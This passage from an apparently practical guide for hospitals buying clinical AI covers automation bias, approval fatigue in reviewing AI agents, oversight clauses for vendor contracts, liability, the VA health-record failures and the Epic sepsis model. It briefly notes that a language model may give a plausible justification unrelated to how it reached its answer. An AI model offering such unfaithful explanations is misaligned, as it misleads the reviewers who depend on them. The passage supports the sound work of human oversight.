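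The evidence for confidence scores is thinner. Sánchez prefers an explicit display of uncertainty to persuasive explanations written after the fact, but this is a recommendation, not a trial result. An informative score can also mislead reviewers. Suppose the software marks 120 of the 600 daily outputs as "low confidence" and 480 as "high confidence", with 15 errors in each group. A low-confidence output is then four times as likely to be wrong (12.5% against about 3%), but reviewers who relax whenever they see "high confidence" will check half of the errors less carefully.

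### What training can be expected to do

Training is the easiest remedy to promise, but the main recent trial gives buyers reason to be cautious about it. Researchers gave six fictitious cases and optional access to ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. For one group, the AI's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

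As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other recent work in which AI support may have helped more when doctors were also trained. A hospital can reasonably train its reviewers, but it shouldn't treat a completed course as evidence that they catch errors. If reviewers practiced on cases from the hospital's own tool and got feedback on what they missed, the hospital could at least measure how often they catch errors.

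### What research on alerts can and can't predict

Most research on decision support describes clinicians who ignore software, whereas automation bias makes them follow it. Research on the first problem may still help predict the second, because they can have the same cause. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that explains both complacency about automation and unchecked acceptance of its advice by how people allocate their attention. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, define alert fatigue partly as a shift from deliberate decisions to mental shortcuts, which would also describe a reviewer who accepts drafts at a glance.

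If few alerts are relevant, a doctor who dismisses them all unread is right most of the time. Similarly, a reviewer at the hypothetical hospital who accepts every draft unread is right 95% of the time. Both habits save effort and usually work, but they fail in the few cases the hospital wanted a human for.

The same person can also move between following wrong advice and ignoring useful advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors, so clinicians don't ignore all alerts. In Kenya, clinicians at Penda Health lost confidence in an AI adviser after it gave poor advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which covers 16 of the clinics, links this loss of confidence to the many useful recommendations that clinicians ignored.

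Buyers can fairly safely apply three lessons from alerts to AI drafts. They should look at results by type of output, check whether reviewers' decisions were right instead of just counting them, and expect reviewers to pay less attention when most of what they see doesn't need it. Override rates for alerts don't apply to drafts, because clinicians dismiss alerts for different reasons than they accept drafts.

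When a hospital removes useless alerts, more of the remaining ones are relevant, which should encourage clinicians to read them. Removing errors from AI drafts can have the opposite effect, because reviewers have more reason to stop looking when errors are rare. Patients still benefit from the more accurate software, but the hospital shouldn't assume that reviewers catch the same share of errors as before.

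### Why general-purpose AI and agents may be harder to review

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* warns that checking a general-purpose system's analysis can mean redoing it, and that the system's own explanation is a poor shortcut. A language model can give a plausible reason for its answer that had little to do with how it produced it. If a police officer reads a risk summary and the system's justification for it, the justification comes from the same source as the summary and isn't independent evidence for it.

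The paper also questions the common advice to reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. An incident summary may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Before allowing light review of an output, any buyer should find out who else will read it and what they will use it to decide.

The paper recommends pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is better evidence. That pause would also cover outputs a reviewer can check in seconds, such as a date copied from a form, so a buyer could reasonably limit the pause to long summaries and open-ended assessments.

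Agents carry out a series of steps instead of producing a single answer, so reviewers may have to approve many steps in each task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to the steps they approve. Suppose the hypothetical hospital replaced its tool with an agent that handled 600 tasks a day and asked for approval at 20 steps in each. Two reviewers with 14 hours between them would face 12,000 requests, with about four seconds for each. If the agent asked only at the two steps in each task that could harm a patient, they would have 42 seconds per request.

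Mitchell and colleagues suggest restricting what an agent may do without approval, grouping related actions so that people can review them together, and letting software check whatever doesn't need human judgment. These measures would help only if the buyer chose the right steps for people to review. An early mistake, such as opening the wrong patient's record, can make every later step look reasonable.

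They also argue that oversight weakens the skill it depends on, because people who only approve work get less practice at doing it. The best clinical evidence for this comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI into colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study compared two three-month periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Regular practice without the AI is still a sensible precaution where staff must be able to take over.

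They also worry that vendors may use approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve confident but wrong summaries, that training could lead the agent to produce more of them. This is a hypothesis, but a buyer can ask whether the vendor trains on decisions made by the buyer's reviewers, and whether anyone checks those decisions first.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objections that people will adapt and that better tools will solve the problem. They argue that agents are changing faster than people can learn to supervise them, and that no display can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation and users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the risk is serious than that decline is inevitable.

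*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which doctors ranked AI outputs by how far they would rely on them. Over-reliance on wrong outputs was 23.9% for an agentic system and 27.4% for a model that reasoned without acting as an agent. Distrust of correct outputs differed much more, at 4.6% for the agentic system and 52.9% for the other model. The agentic system's design seems to have helped doctors recognise correct answers much more than it helped them notice wrong ones. The doctors were judging finished answers, which is easier than approving an agent's actions while it works.

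## Writing oversight into the contract

The hypothetical hospital has the vendor's answers to its six questions about oversight, but those answers bind the vendor only if the contract includes them. Many contracts state that the signed document replaces everything either side said earlier, so a promise made in a sales demonstration can lapse when the buyer signs.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a public buyer can make a principle enforceable by working out what it requires of the software and its users, then writing that into a clause. A clause can set a minimum that every bidder must meet, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition that the buyer tests before deployment. In one of the paper's examples, a human operator can override every AI recommendation, and the software logs both the recommendation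 and the final decision.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that such a control can exist but be unusable, much like the override in Poland's job centres. A clause therefore needs a requirement, a measure, evidence and a remedy. For the promise that a clinician reviews every output, the requirement is that the software holds each output until a clinician accepts it. The measure is the number of outputs that reach a patient's record without acceptance, which should be zero. The evidence is a log that the hospital can compare with its records, and the remedy might be a right to suspend the software without paying for it.

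The table does the same for ten subjects. Its figures are for the hypothetical hospital, where a proper review takes three minutes, so a reviewer can check 140 outputs in seven hours.

| Subject | Requirement and measure | Evidence | Remedy | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review-time budget | A trained reviewer can check an output in three minutes on average, including difficult cases. | Timed reviews of a sample that both sides agree on | The vendor improves the display or pays towards the extra review time. | Vendor (display), hospital (hours) |
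| Volume ceiling | The software produces no more than 140 outputs a day for each reviewer on duty. | Daily counts of outputs and reviewers | The software stops at the ceiling and staff do the rest by hand. | Both |
| Read order | Where reviewers must judge first, the software hides the AI result until they save an answer. | Times of the saved answer and the first display of the result | The hospital can switch the feature off, without charge, until the vendor fixes it. | Vendor |
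| Override logging | The software records every acceptance, edit and rejection, with the user, time and model version. | Test decisions that the hospital compares with the log | The vendor credits part of the monthly fee. | Vendor |
| Access to logs | The hospital can export the whole log every day in a common format. | A trial export | The hospital withholds part of the price until the export works. | Vendor |
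| Control of thresholds | Only people the hospital names can change an alert threshold. | A record of each change and who made it | The vendor restores the old setting within a day and helps find affected patients. | Both |
| Model changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice and its test results, and the hospital can postpone the change. | A version number on every output | The hospital can suspend the software and stop paying. | Vendor |
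| Acceptance test | The installed system passes agreed tests with the hospital's own cases and reviewers. | Signed results | The vendor corrects the fault and repeats the test. After a second failure, it refunds the hospital. | Both |
| Freedom to report | Staff can describe safety problems to regulators, researchers and other customers. | The contract's confidentiality terms | Any term that forbids this has no effect. | Vendor |
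| Stop and exit | The hospital can switch the software off at once, and can leave if the vendor doesn't fix a serious fault. | A rehearsed shutdown and a full export of data | Fees end and the vendor helps with the transfer. | Both |

A vendor may have good reasons to resist some of these terms. If it runs one version of its software for every customer, it can't keep an old model going for one hospital. It may also build its product on another company's language model and get little warning when that company retires the model. The hospital can then settle for a right to suspend the software while its reviewers test the new version, provided staff can do the work by hand.

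A small hospital may not have enough bargaining power to win all ten terms. Starting with the logs is more useful than starting with the largest financial penalty, because the hospital needs logs to prove that the vendor has broken almost any of the other terms.

### What only the buyer can guarantee

Staffing is outside the vendor's control. If the hospital made it a contractual obligation of its own and later fell below the six reviewers it needs, the vendor could blame any missed error on that breach. The hospital would do better to record the commitment where its own managers have to answer for it, such as in the budget for the purchase and, in England, the hazard log. The contract can then tie the software's output to staffing through the volume ceiling. With four reviewers on duty, the software would stop at 560 outputs and leave 40 cases for staff to do by hand. A staff shortage would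 then reduce the savings from the software, but each output would still get its three minutes of review.

Pricing can undermine this arrangement. Suppose the hospital agrees to pay for at least 600 outputs a day, but its two reviewers can check only 280. It would be paying for 320 outputs a day that it shouldn't use, and a manager who sees that bill has a reason to ask the reviewers to go faster. A fixed monthly fee removes that pressure. The vendor may want a higher fee in return, which the hospital should include in the business case along with the reviewers' salaries.

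The vendor can supply practice cases and explain the system's known weaknesses, but only the hospital can release staff from other work to attend training.

### What health record contracts taught

Hospitals met many of these problems when they bought electronic health records. In a 2009 article in the medical journal JAMA, Ross Koppel and David Kreda discussed "hold harmless" clauses, in which a customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for certain losses. They argued that these clauses left vendors almost free of liability when their software contributed to harm, even if clinicians had followed the vendor's instructions. Vendors relied on the idea that clinicians are "learned intermediaries", professionals with the expertise to catch the software's mistakes. An AI vendor can use the claim that "the clinician stays in control" to avoid liability in the same way.

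Some contracts also restricted what customers could say about defects, or stopped them from sharing screenshots. A hospital that found a confusing medication display might be unable to show it to another hospital with the same software. This made it harder to learn how common a fault was.

Congress banned such gag terms for certified health record software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under a federal rule from 2020, a developer can't stop customers from discussing subjects such as the software's usability, its security and their experience using it. The developer must generally allow screenshots, though it can set limited conditions, for example to protect another company's material. Reports to government agencies about safety hazards have stronger protection.

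The ban applies only to developers in the federal certification programme. An AI company outside the programme can still offer a contract with broad confidentiality terms, so the table includes freedom to report. The ban also does not cover hold-harmless clauses, so a hospital has to negotiate those itself.

The federal health IT office published a guide to these negotiations, *EHR Contracts Untangled*, in 2016. It explains vendors' usual terms and suggests alternative wording on performance, safety, access to data, liability and switching to another product. An AI buyer can still use much of it, but it came out years before hospitals began buying language models, so the buyer has to add its own terms on matters such as model changes and read order.

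### Veterans Affairs and Oracle Health

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. In May 2018 it signed a ten-year contract for a new health record system with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health. The estimated cost has since grown from $16 billion to as much as $50 billion. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, was the first to use the system, starting on 24 October 2020. Four days later, a staff member reported missing orders.

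The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), investigated. Its report, *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), explains that doctors chose each order's destination from a drop-down menu, but the software didn't recognise some of the choices for that type of order. It accepted the doctor's signature anyway and sent the order to an "unknown queue", without telling the doctor that nobody had received it. More than 11,000 orders failed to arrive between October 2020 and June 2021. VA's old system would have alerted the doctor and refused the signature.

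VA's clinical reviewers identified 149 adverse events among the affected patients and rated two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, the software failed to deliver an order for follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The patient later called a crisis line while holding a razor and was hospitalized.

The inspectors found no evidence that the vendor had given VA usable information about the queue before go-live, although the term had appeared on the vendor's online help forum as early as 2014. VA's deputy secretary disagreed, saying that the two organisations had developed the queue together and that human error was the main reason for unfilled orders. The deputy secretary added that about 77% of the orders were for radiology and hadn't actually gone unfilled. The inspectors answered that the software had let doctors sign invalid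 orders, and that staff had to deal with every radiology order in the queue. If the contract had required a signed list of every place where an order could get stuck, the two sides would have had less to dispute.

Repairs took well over a year. The vendor removed the unmatched destinations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022. VA staff couldn't produce their own list of stuck orders until March 2022. That June, a VA executive said the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had checked it that morning and found 522.

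The queue was one of many problems. VA OIG (2022) told Congress that VA had identified 1,134 patient safety events related to the new system by May 2022. According to later testimony from VA OIG (2024), VA's leaders knew in 2021 that users were struggling but still chose to introduce the system at four more medical centres. After it reached Columbus, Ohio, in April 2022, the inspectors found that safety and usability problems already known from Spokane persisted. VA halted further deployments in July 2022, except for one at a centre in North Chicago in March 2024.

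In May 2023 VA renegotiated the contract. According to Healthcare IT News' *VA renews Oracle Cerner EHR modernization contract, with renegotiated terms*, the new version had 28 performance measures that could earn VA credits (money back from the vendor). VA said past outages would have earned it 30 times as much in credits under the new terms. In *Following Pressure from Tester, VA Announces Tougher Electronic Health Record Modernization Contract*, the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee also welcomed the shorter contract term.

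It is hard to judge how strong these terms were. A thirtyfold increase means little without the original amount, and the Spokesman-Review's *VA, Oracle Cerner agree on modified contract for troubled computer system* reports that VA declined to share details of the measures. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s $5 Billion Health IT Contract Adds Penalties, Oversight* says the changes covered four areas: reliability, responsiveness, links with other health systems, and links with other software. But VA's announcement specified only one measure, system outages. That measure couldn't have revealed the unknown queue, because the system was running normally while it lost the orders. Some of the unpublished measures may have covered failures of that kind.

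A later audit, VA OIG's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System* (2024), examined 360 major incidents, such as outages and slowdowns, from between October 2020 and August 2022, and looked closely at 35 of them. About 77% of the hours of disruption in that sample came from poorly controlled system changes and gaps in monitoring. In one case, an update corrupted the login details of about 870 users.

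The auditors traced the weak controls to how VA and Cerner had written the 2018 contract. The contract didn't define a major incident until May 2020. It required Cerner to act "immediately" but set no deadline for notifying VA, so the auditors couldn't tell whether Cerner had been late. VA relied on Cerner's own reports of incidents and had no formal procedure for verifying the performance figures or the credits that depended on them. A vendor in that position loses money by reporting its failures fully. The hypothetical hospital needs its own copy of the logs for the same reason.

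VA had failures of its own that no vendor contract could have fixed. An official described VA's internal recovery times as "aspirational". It didn't sign national instructions for what clinicians should do during an outage until May 2024, more than three and a half years after the first go-live.

Incidents may have become less frequent under the tougher 2023 contract terms, but they continued until at least March 2024.

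The 2023 agreement replaced a five-year term with five one-year terms. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that VA awarded the third of these in May 2025, so the next renewal decision was due in May 2026. VA had planned to resume the rollout during 2026 at 13 sites, beginning with four in Michigan. Annual renewal lets VA renegotiate or leave, but leaving becomes harder with each hospital that moves its records to the new system.

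### Two clauses for the hypothetical hospital

The clauses below apply these lessons. They rely on the contract defining an "Output", a "Reviewer" and a "Test Set" of the hospital's past cases. A lawyer would have to adapt the clauses to local law and the rest of the agreement.

> **Clause 1. Review before use**
>
> 1.1 The Software will hold each Output until a Reviewer opens it and accepts it individually. Until then, the Output will not appear in a patient's record, an order or a message. The passage of time, an update or a restart will not release it.
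>
> 1.2 The Hospital will set a Daily Limit according to the number of Reviewers on duty. When the Software reaches the Daily Limit, it will produce no more Outputs that day and will list the remaining cases for staff.
>
> 1.3 If the Software cannot deliver an accepted Output, it will alert the Reviewer within five minutes and keep the Output on a list that the Hospital can see at any time.
>
> 1.4 If an Output takes effect without acceptance, the Supplier will notify the Hospital within 24 hours of discovering this and identify every affected patient within three days. The Hospital may suspend the Software and will owe no fees while it is suspended.

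"Will hold" is the most important wording in clause 1.1. If the clause said instead that the software "allows a Reviewer to check each Output", a vendor could comply while unread outputs went into the record at midnight. The word "individually" rules out a button that accepts the whole queue at once. Holding outputs can cause harm if an urgent one waits too long, so the hospital needs an alert for overdue outputs and a named deputy to deal with them.

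Clause 1.3 comes from the VA case. An AI draft that a reviewer has approved can still get lost on its way to the pharmacy or the clinic, and the reviewer will reasonably assume it arrived.

The clause guarantees only that a reviewer has opened each output. Whether the reviewer also compared it with the evidence depends on the time, display and working conditions the hospital provides.

> **Clause 2. Changes and records**
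>
> 2.1 The Supplier will give the Hospital 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions, its thresholds or the review screen that could affect Outputs or how Reviewers judge them. The notice will include results on the Test Set.
>
> 2.2 The Hospital may postpone the change until its Reviewers have tested it. If the Supplier must act sooner to remove a danger or a security flaw, it will notify the Hospital within 24 hours, and the Hospital may suspend the Software while testing the change.
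>
> 2.3 For each Output, the Software will record the version that produced it, when a Reviewer opened it, what the Reviewer decided and any text the Reviewer changed. The Hospital may export and keep this record without charge.
>
> 2.4 Nothing in this Agreement prevents the Hospital or its staff from reporting a suspected safety problem to regulators, researchers or other customers, including with screenshots that do not identify a patient.

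Clause 2.1 mentions instructions because many AI products consist of a general language model and written instructions from the vendor. The vendor can edit those instructions to change what the product writes without changing the model. The clause includes the review screen because moving the evidence into a separate window could lower the catch rate even if the outputs stayed the same.

The exception in 2.2 keeps the notice period from delaying an urgent repair. A vendor could abuse it by calling every update urgent, but would then risk a suspension each time. Clause 2.3 lets the hospital check the vendor's reports, something VA had no formal procedure for.

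### Templates a buyer can start from

Buyers can draw on existing contract terms and guidance. In March 2025, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that the city of San José launched in 2023, offers a fact sheet for vendors to fill in and standard terms to attach to a contract. In 2025, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 3119, a standard on how to run an AI purchase.

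Abbasi and colleagues sort requirements into five groups, which cover explanations, human control, users' skills and workload, traceable decisions, and predictable behaviour as the system changes. The group on skills and workload is unusual and useful because it includes the mental effort of review among the things a buyer can set requirements for.

| Template | What it supplies | What the hypothetical hospital would have to add |
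|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Contract wording that follows the AI Act | Review times, acceptance, payment and liability |
| GovAI Coalition documents | Questions for vendors and standard terms | Clinical detail and measures of review |
| IEEE 3119 | A process that runs from defining the problem to monitoring the contract | The wording of its own clauses |
| Abbasi and colleagues' taxonomy | Groups of requirements, matched to stages of a purchase | Figures, evidence and remedies |

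The hypothetical hospital could take its wording from the EU clauses and use the taxonomy to look for gaps. A European buyer can also use the EU clauses to impose duties like those in Article 14 by contract now, instead of waiting until 2027 or 2028. But the clauses follow the Act closely, so they share its emphasis on what a reviewer is able to do.

There seems to be no good evidence that any of the four templates changes how people review AI. Abbasi and colleagues derived their taxonomy from earlier literature and leave testing it to future work. No published study appears to compare reviewers' work under contracts with and without any of these templates. Such a study would be difficult because organisations that choose careful contracts probably differ in other ways too. The templates are still worth using because they can save a buyer drafting time and help it avoid omissions.

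### Who pays when review fails

The contract also has to settle who pays if a wrong output harms a patient. Doctors, vendors and hospitals disagree about this, and their argument centres on the promise of human review.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in The BMJ, argues that such review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. In its hypothetical example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. The radiographers who went along with AI flags in NHS hospitals described the same pressure.

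The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, made a similar case in an issue brief in autumn 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. It argues that doctors shouldn't be relied on to stop AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others build and deploy it. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses. Such a clause could make a hospital pay for a claim against its vendor.

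*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November and called for legislation to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Vendors would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals would be responsible for harm from errors in products they require doctors to use. The AMA presents its framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation, but it also represents doctors, whose liability would shrink.

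Vendors can reply that they never see the patient and don't decide how many reviewers a hospital employs. A vendor that had to pay for every missed error would be insuring the hospital's staffing decisions, and would raise its prices to match. The law has sometimes supported vendors that leave the decision to a clinician. Bettelheim and Owens cite a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

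Some vendors accept liability when there is no reviewer. Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Its founder, Michael Abramoff, has said that developers of autonomous AI should be liable for its output, and that the company has followed this principle for years. This is one company's account of its own policy, but it fits the vendors' wider argument that whoever has control should bear the liability.

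That argument is persuasive only if the reviewer has real control. The hypothetical hospital has only two reviewers, who would formally have the final decision but not enough time to make it properly. Neither the reviewers nor the vendor chose that staffing. If a reviewer misses an error, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility, and the vendor should bear some if it sold the tool on the basis that two people would be enough.

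A contract can follow the same reasoning. The vendor would pay for harm from faults it controls, such as an output that enters a record without being accepted or a model change it didn't announce. The hospital would pay if it removed the volume ceiling or let untrained staff review outputs. Suppose an unannounced update raises the error rate from 5% to 10%. If six reviewers still catch a third of errors, 40 wrong outputs a day would get through instead of 20, and the vendor would be responsible for the increase. The two sides may be unable to tell which of the 40 came from the update, so the contract should state how they will share the cost of a claim in that case.

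Such terms divide the bill between the vendor and the hospital, but the hospital keeps its duties to its patients. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah points out that existing laws apply to AI even if they never mention it. The vendor may also be unable to pay. One NHS trust lost its chest X-ray tool when the supplier went bankrupt, and a hospital with a claim against such a supplier might recover nothing. The insurance that the AMA demands that vendors carry would therefore protect hospitals as well as doctors, and a buyer can require it in a contract without waiting for a new law.

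## Testing the installed system before it goes live

The contract can make payment depend on an acceptance test, but the hospital still has to decide what to test and find people to do it. Certification bodies and regulators examine a product before any hospital has chosen its settings, connected it to other software or run it on its own patients. Any of these can make a sound product fail, so the hospital needs its own test, though a vendor may object that the product has already been examined.

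### What certification leaves untested

Certification doesn't guarantee that the vendor tested its own version thoroughly. In 2015 Raj Ratwani and colleagues examined usability reports from 41 vendors of certified American health record software. Fourteen vendors hadn't described their design process, although certification required them to, and 63% had tested their product on fewer than the recommended 15 people.

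Ratwani's team later watched emergency doctors carry out the same tasks at four sites, two with Epic's record system and two with Cerner's. The error rate for prescribing a steroid in gradually falling doses ranged from about 17% at one site to 50% at another. Performance also varied between sites with the same vendor.

A vendor can also prepare for the certification test instead of meeting the standard behind it. In 2017 the electronic health records vendor eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that the company had misrepresented what its software could do (US Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*). The company also allegedly hid from the certifying body that the software didn't qualify (American Hospital Association, *EHR vendor to pay $155 million to settle FCA allegations*,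 2017).

To qualify, eClinicalWorks' software had to retrieve any drug code from a comprehensive database. According to RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds*, the company allegedly typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the software instead. A settlement resolved the allegations without a trial. A buyer can guard against this by keeping its acceptance cases secret from the vendor and separate from any test set the vendor uses to check updates.

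Regulatory clearance of an AI device doesn't mean that anyone has tried it in ordinary care. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, cite an earlier count of nearly 300 AI devices that the FDA had approved or cleared, of which only a few had gone through prospective randomised trials. They found 86 trials of clinical AI themselves, but 54 were single-centre trials, so another hospital couldn't assume the same results.

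### Entering dangerous orders into a live system

American hospitals can test their installed record systems with a tool run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organisation. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Staff enter invented patients into the hospital's system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them, including combinations and doses that have injured or killed real patients, and records whether the software warns about each order or blocks it. Some of the orders are harmless, so a hospital can't score well by making the software warn about everything.

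Between 2009 and 2018, 2,314 hospitals took the test at least once. The average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%, so in 2018 the installed systems still gave no warning about roughly a third of the dangerous orders. They caught 98.4% of orders for drugs to which the patient had a recorded allergy, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis. The choice of vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in scores. The hospitals had volunteered, so Classen and colleagues suspect that American hospitals as a whole would do worse.

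Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, isolated the effect of local settings. They ran the test on Medi-Span, a database that supplies the rules behind drug alerts, with every alert switched on. They compared its score with the 2018 results of hospitals that had installed the same product.

| Type of order | Every alert switched on | Average installed hospital |
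|---|---|---|
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Drug unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100%, and the brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation. Two of the researchers work for Medi-Span's owner, which benefits from a finding that customers' settings are to blame. But the earlier Leapfrog results also varied widely among customers of the same vendor.

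The 94% isn't necessarily a target, because a hospital that switched on every alert might overwhelm its doctors. The hospitals also did much better than the factory version on wrong routes, so local changes can improve safety. A buyer can't tell whether its changes have helped until it tests them. Even a perfect Leapfrog score shows only that the right alerts appear, and doctors may still dismiss them unread.

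### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, whose record systems cover about 41% of the American inpatient market, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Critics quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* attributed the wide adoption to loose federal regulation and to how easily the model fitted into the record system.

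Epic reported an AUROC, a measure of the model's accuracy, of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published an independent test of the model. They compared the scores it had calculated at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 with records of which patients developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. The table gives the results when a score of 6 or more triggers an alert.

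| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Stays that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases that triggered an alert (sensitivity) | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Alerts that were correct (PPV) | 843 of 6,971 (12%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The last row comes closest to measuring what a hospital would gain. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in most of the sepsis cases that the model flagged. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

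AUROC is easy to misread. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that the model identified people at risk "just 63 percent of the time", but at this threshold it identified 33% of them. A buyer who sees only an AUROC can't tell how many patients a model will miss or how many false alarms staff will have to handle.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also called their threshold low, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients, and argued that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed.

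Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alerts. But the Michigan team's threshold was within Epic's recommended range and already missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and a higher one would have missed more. Epic's point about tuning supports local testing, since a hospital that simply switched the model on wouldn't have tuned it.

The two sides had also measured different things. In a report quoted by TechTarget, Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

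Another Michigan study, published in 2024, tested whether this made the model look better than it was. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2024) explains that the model appeared accurate when researchers included scores from after patients had received tests or treatment, when clinicians already suspected sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before treatment, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip. Epic replied in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that its model was still the most accurate scoring system in the study.

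Elsewhere, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the independent studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below Epic's entire range.

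One hospital had much better results, with a sensitivity of 86%, a PPV of 34%, and a 44% fall in the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this study also relied on billing codes. Staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

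### Version 2 of the model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

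| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | PPV | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

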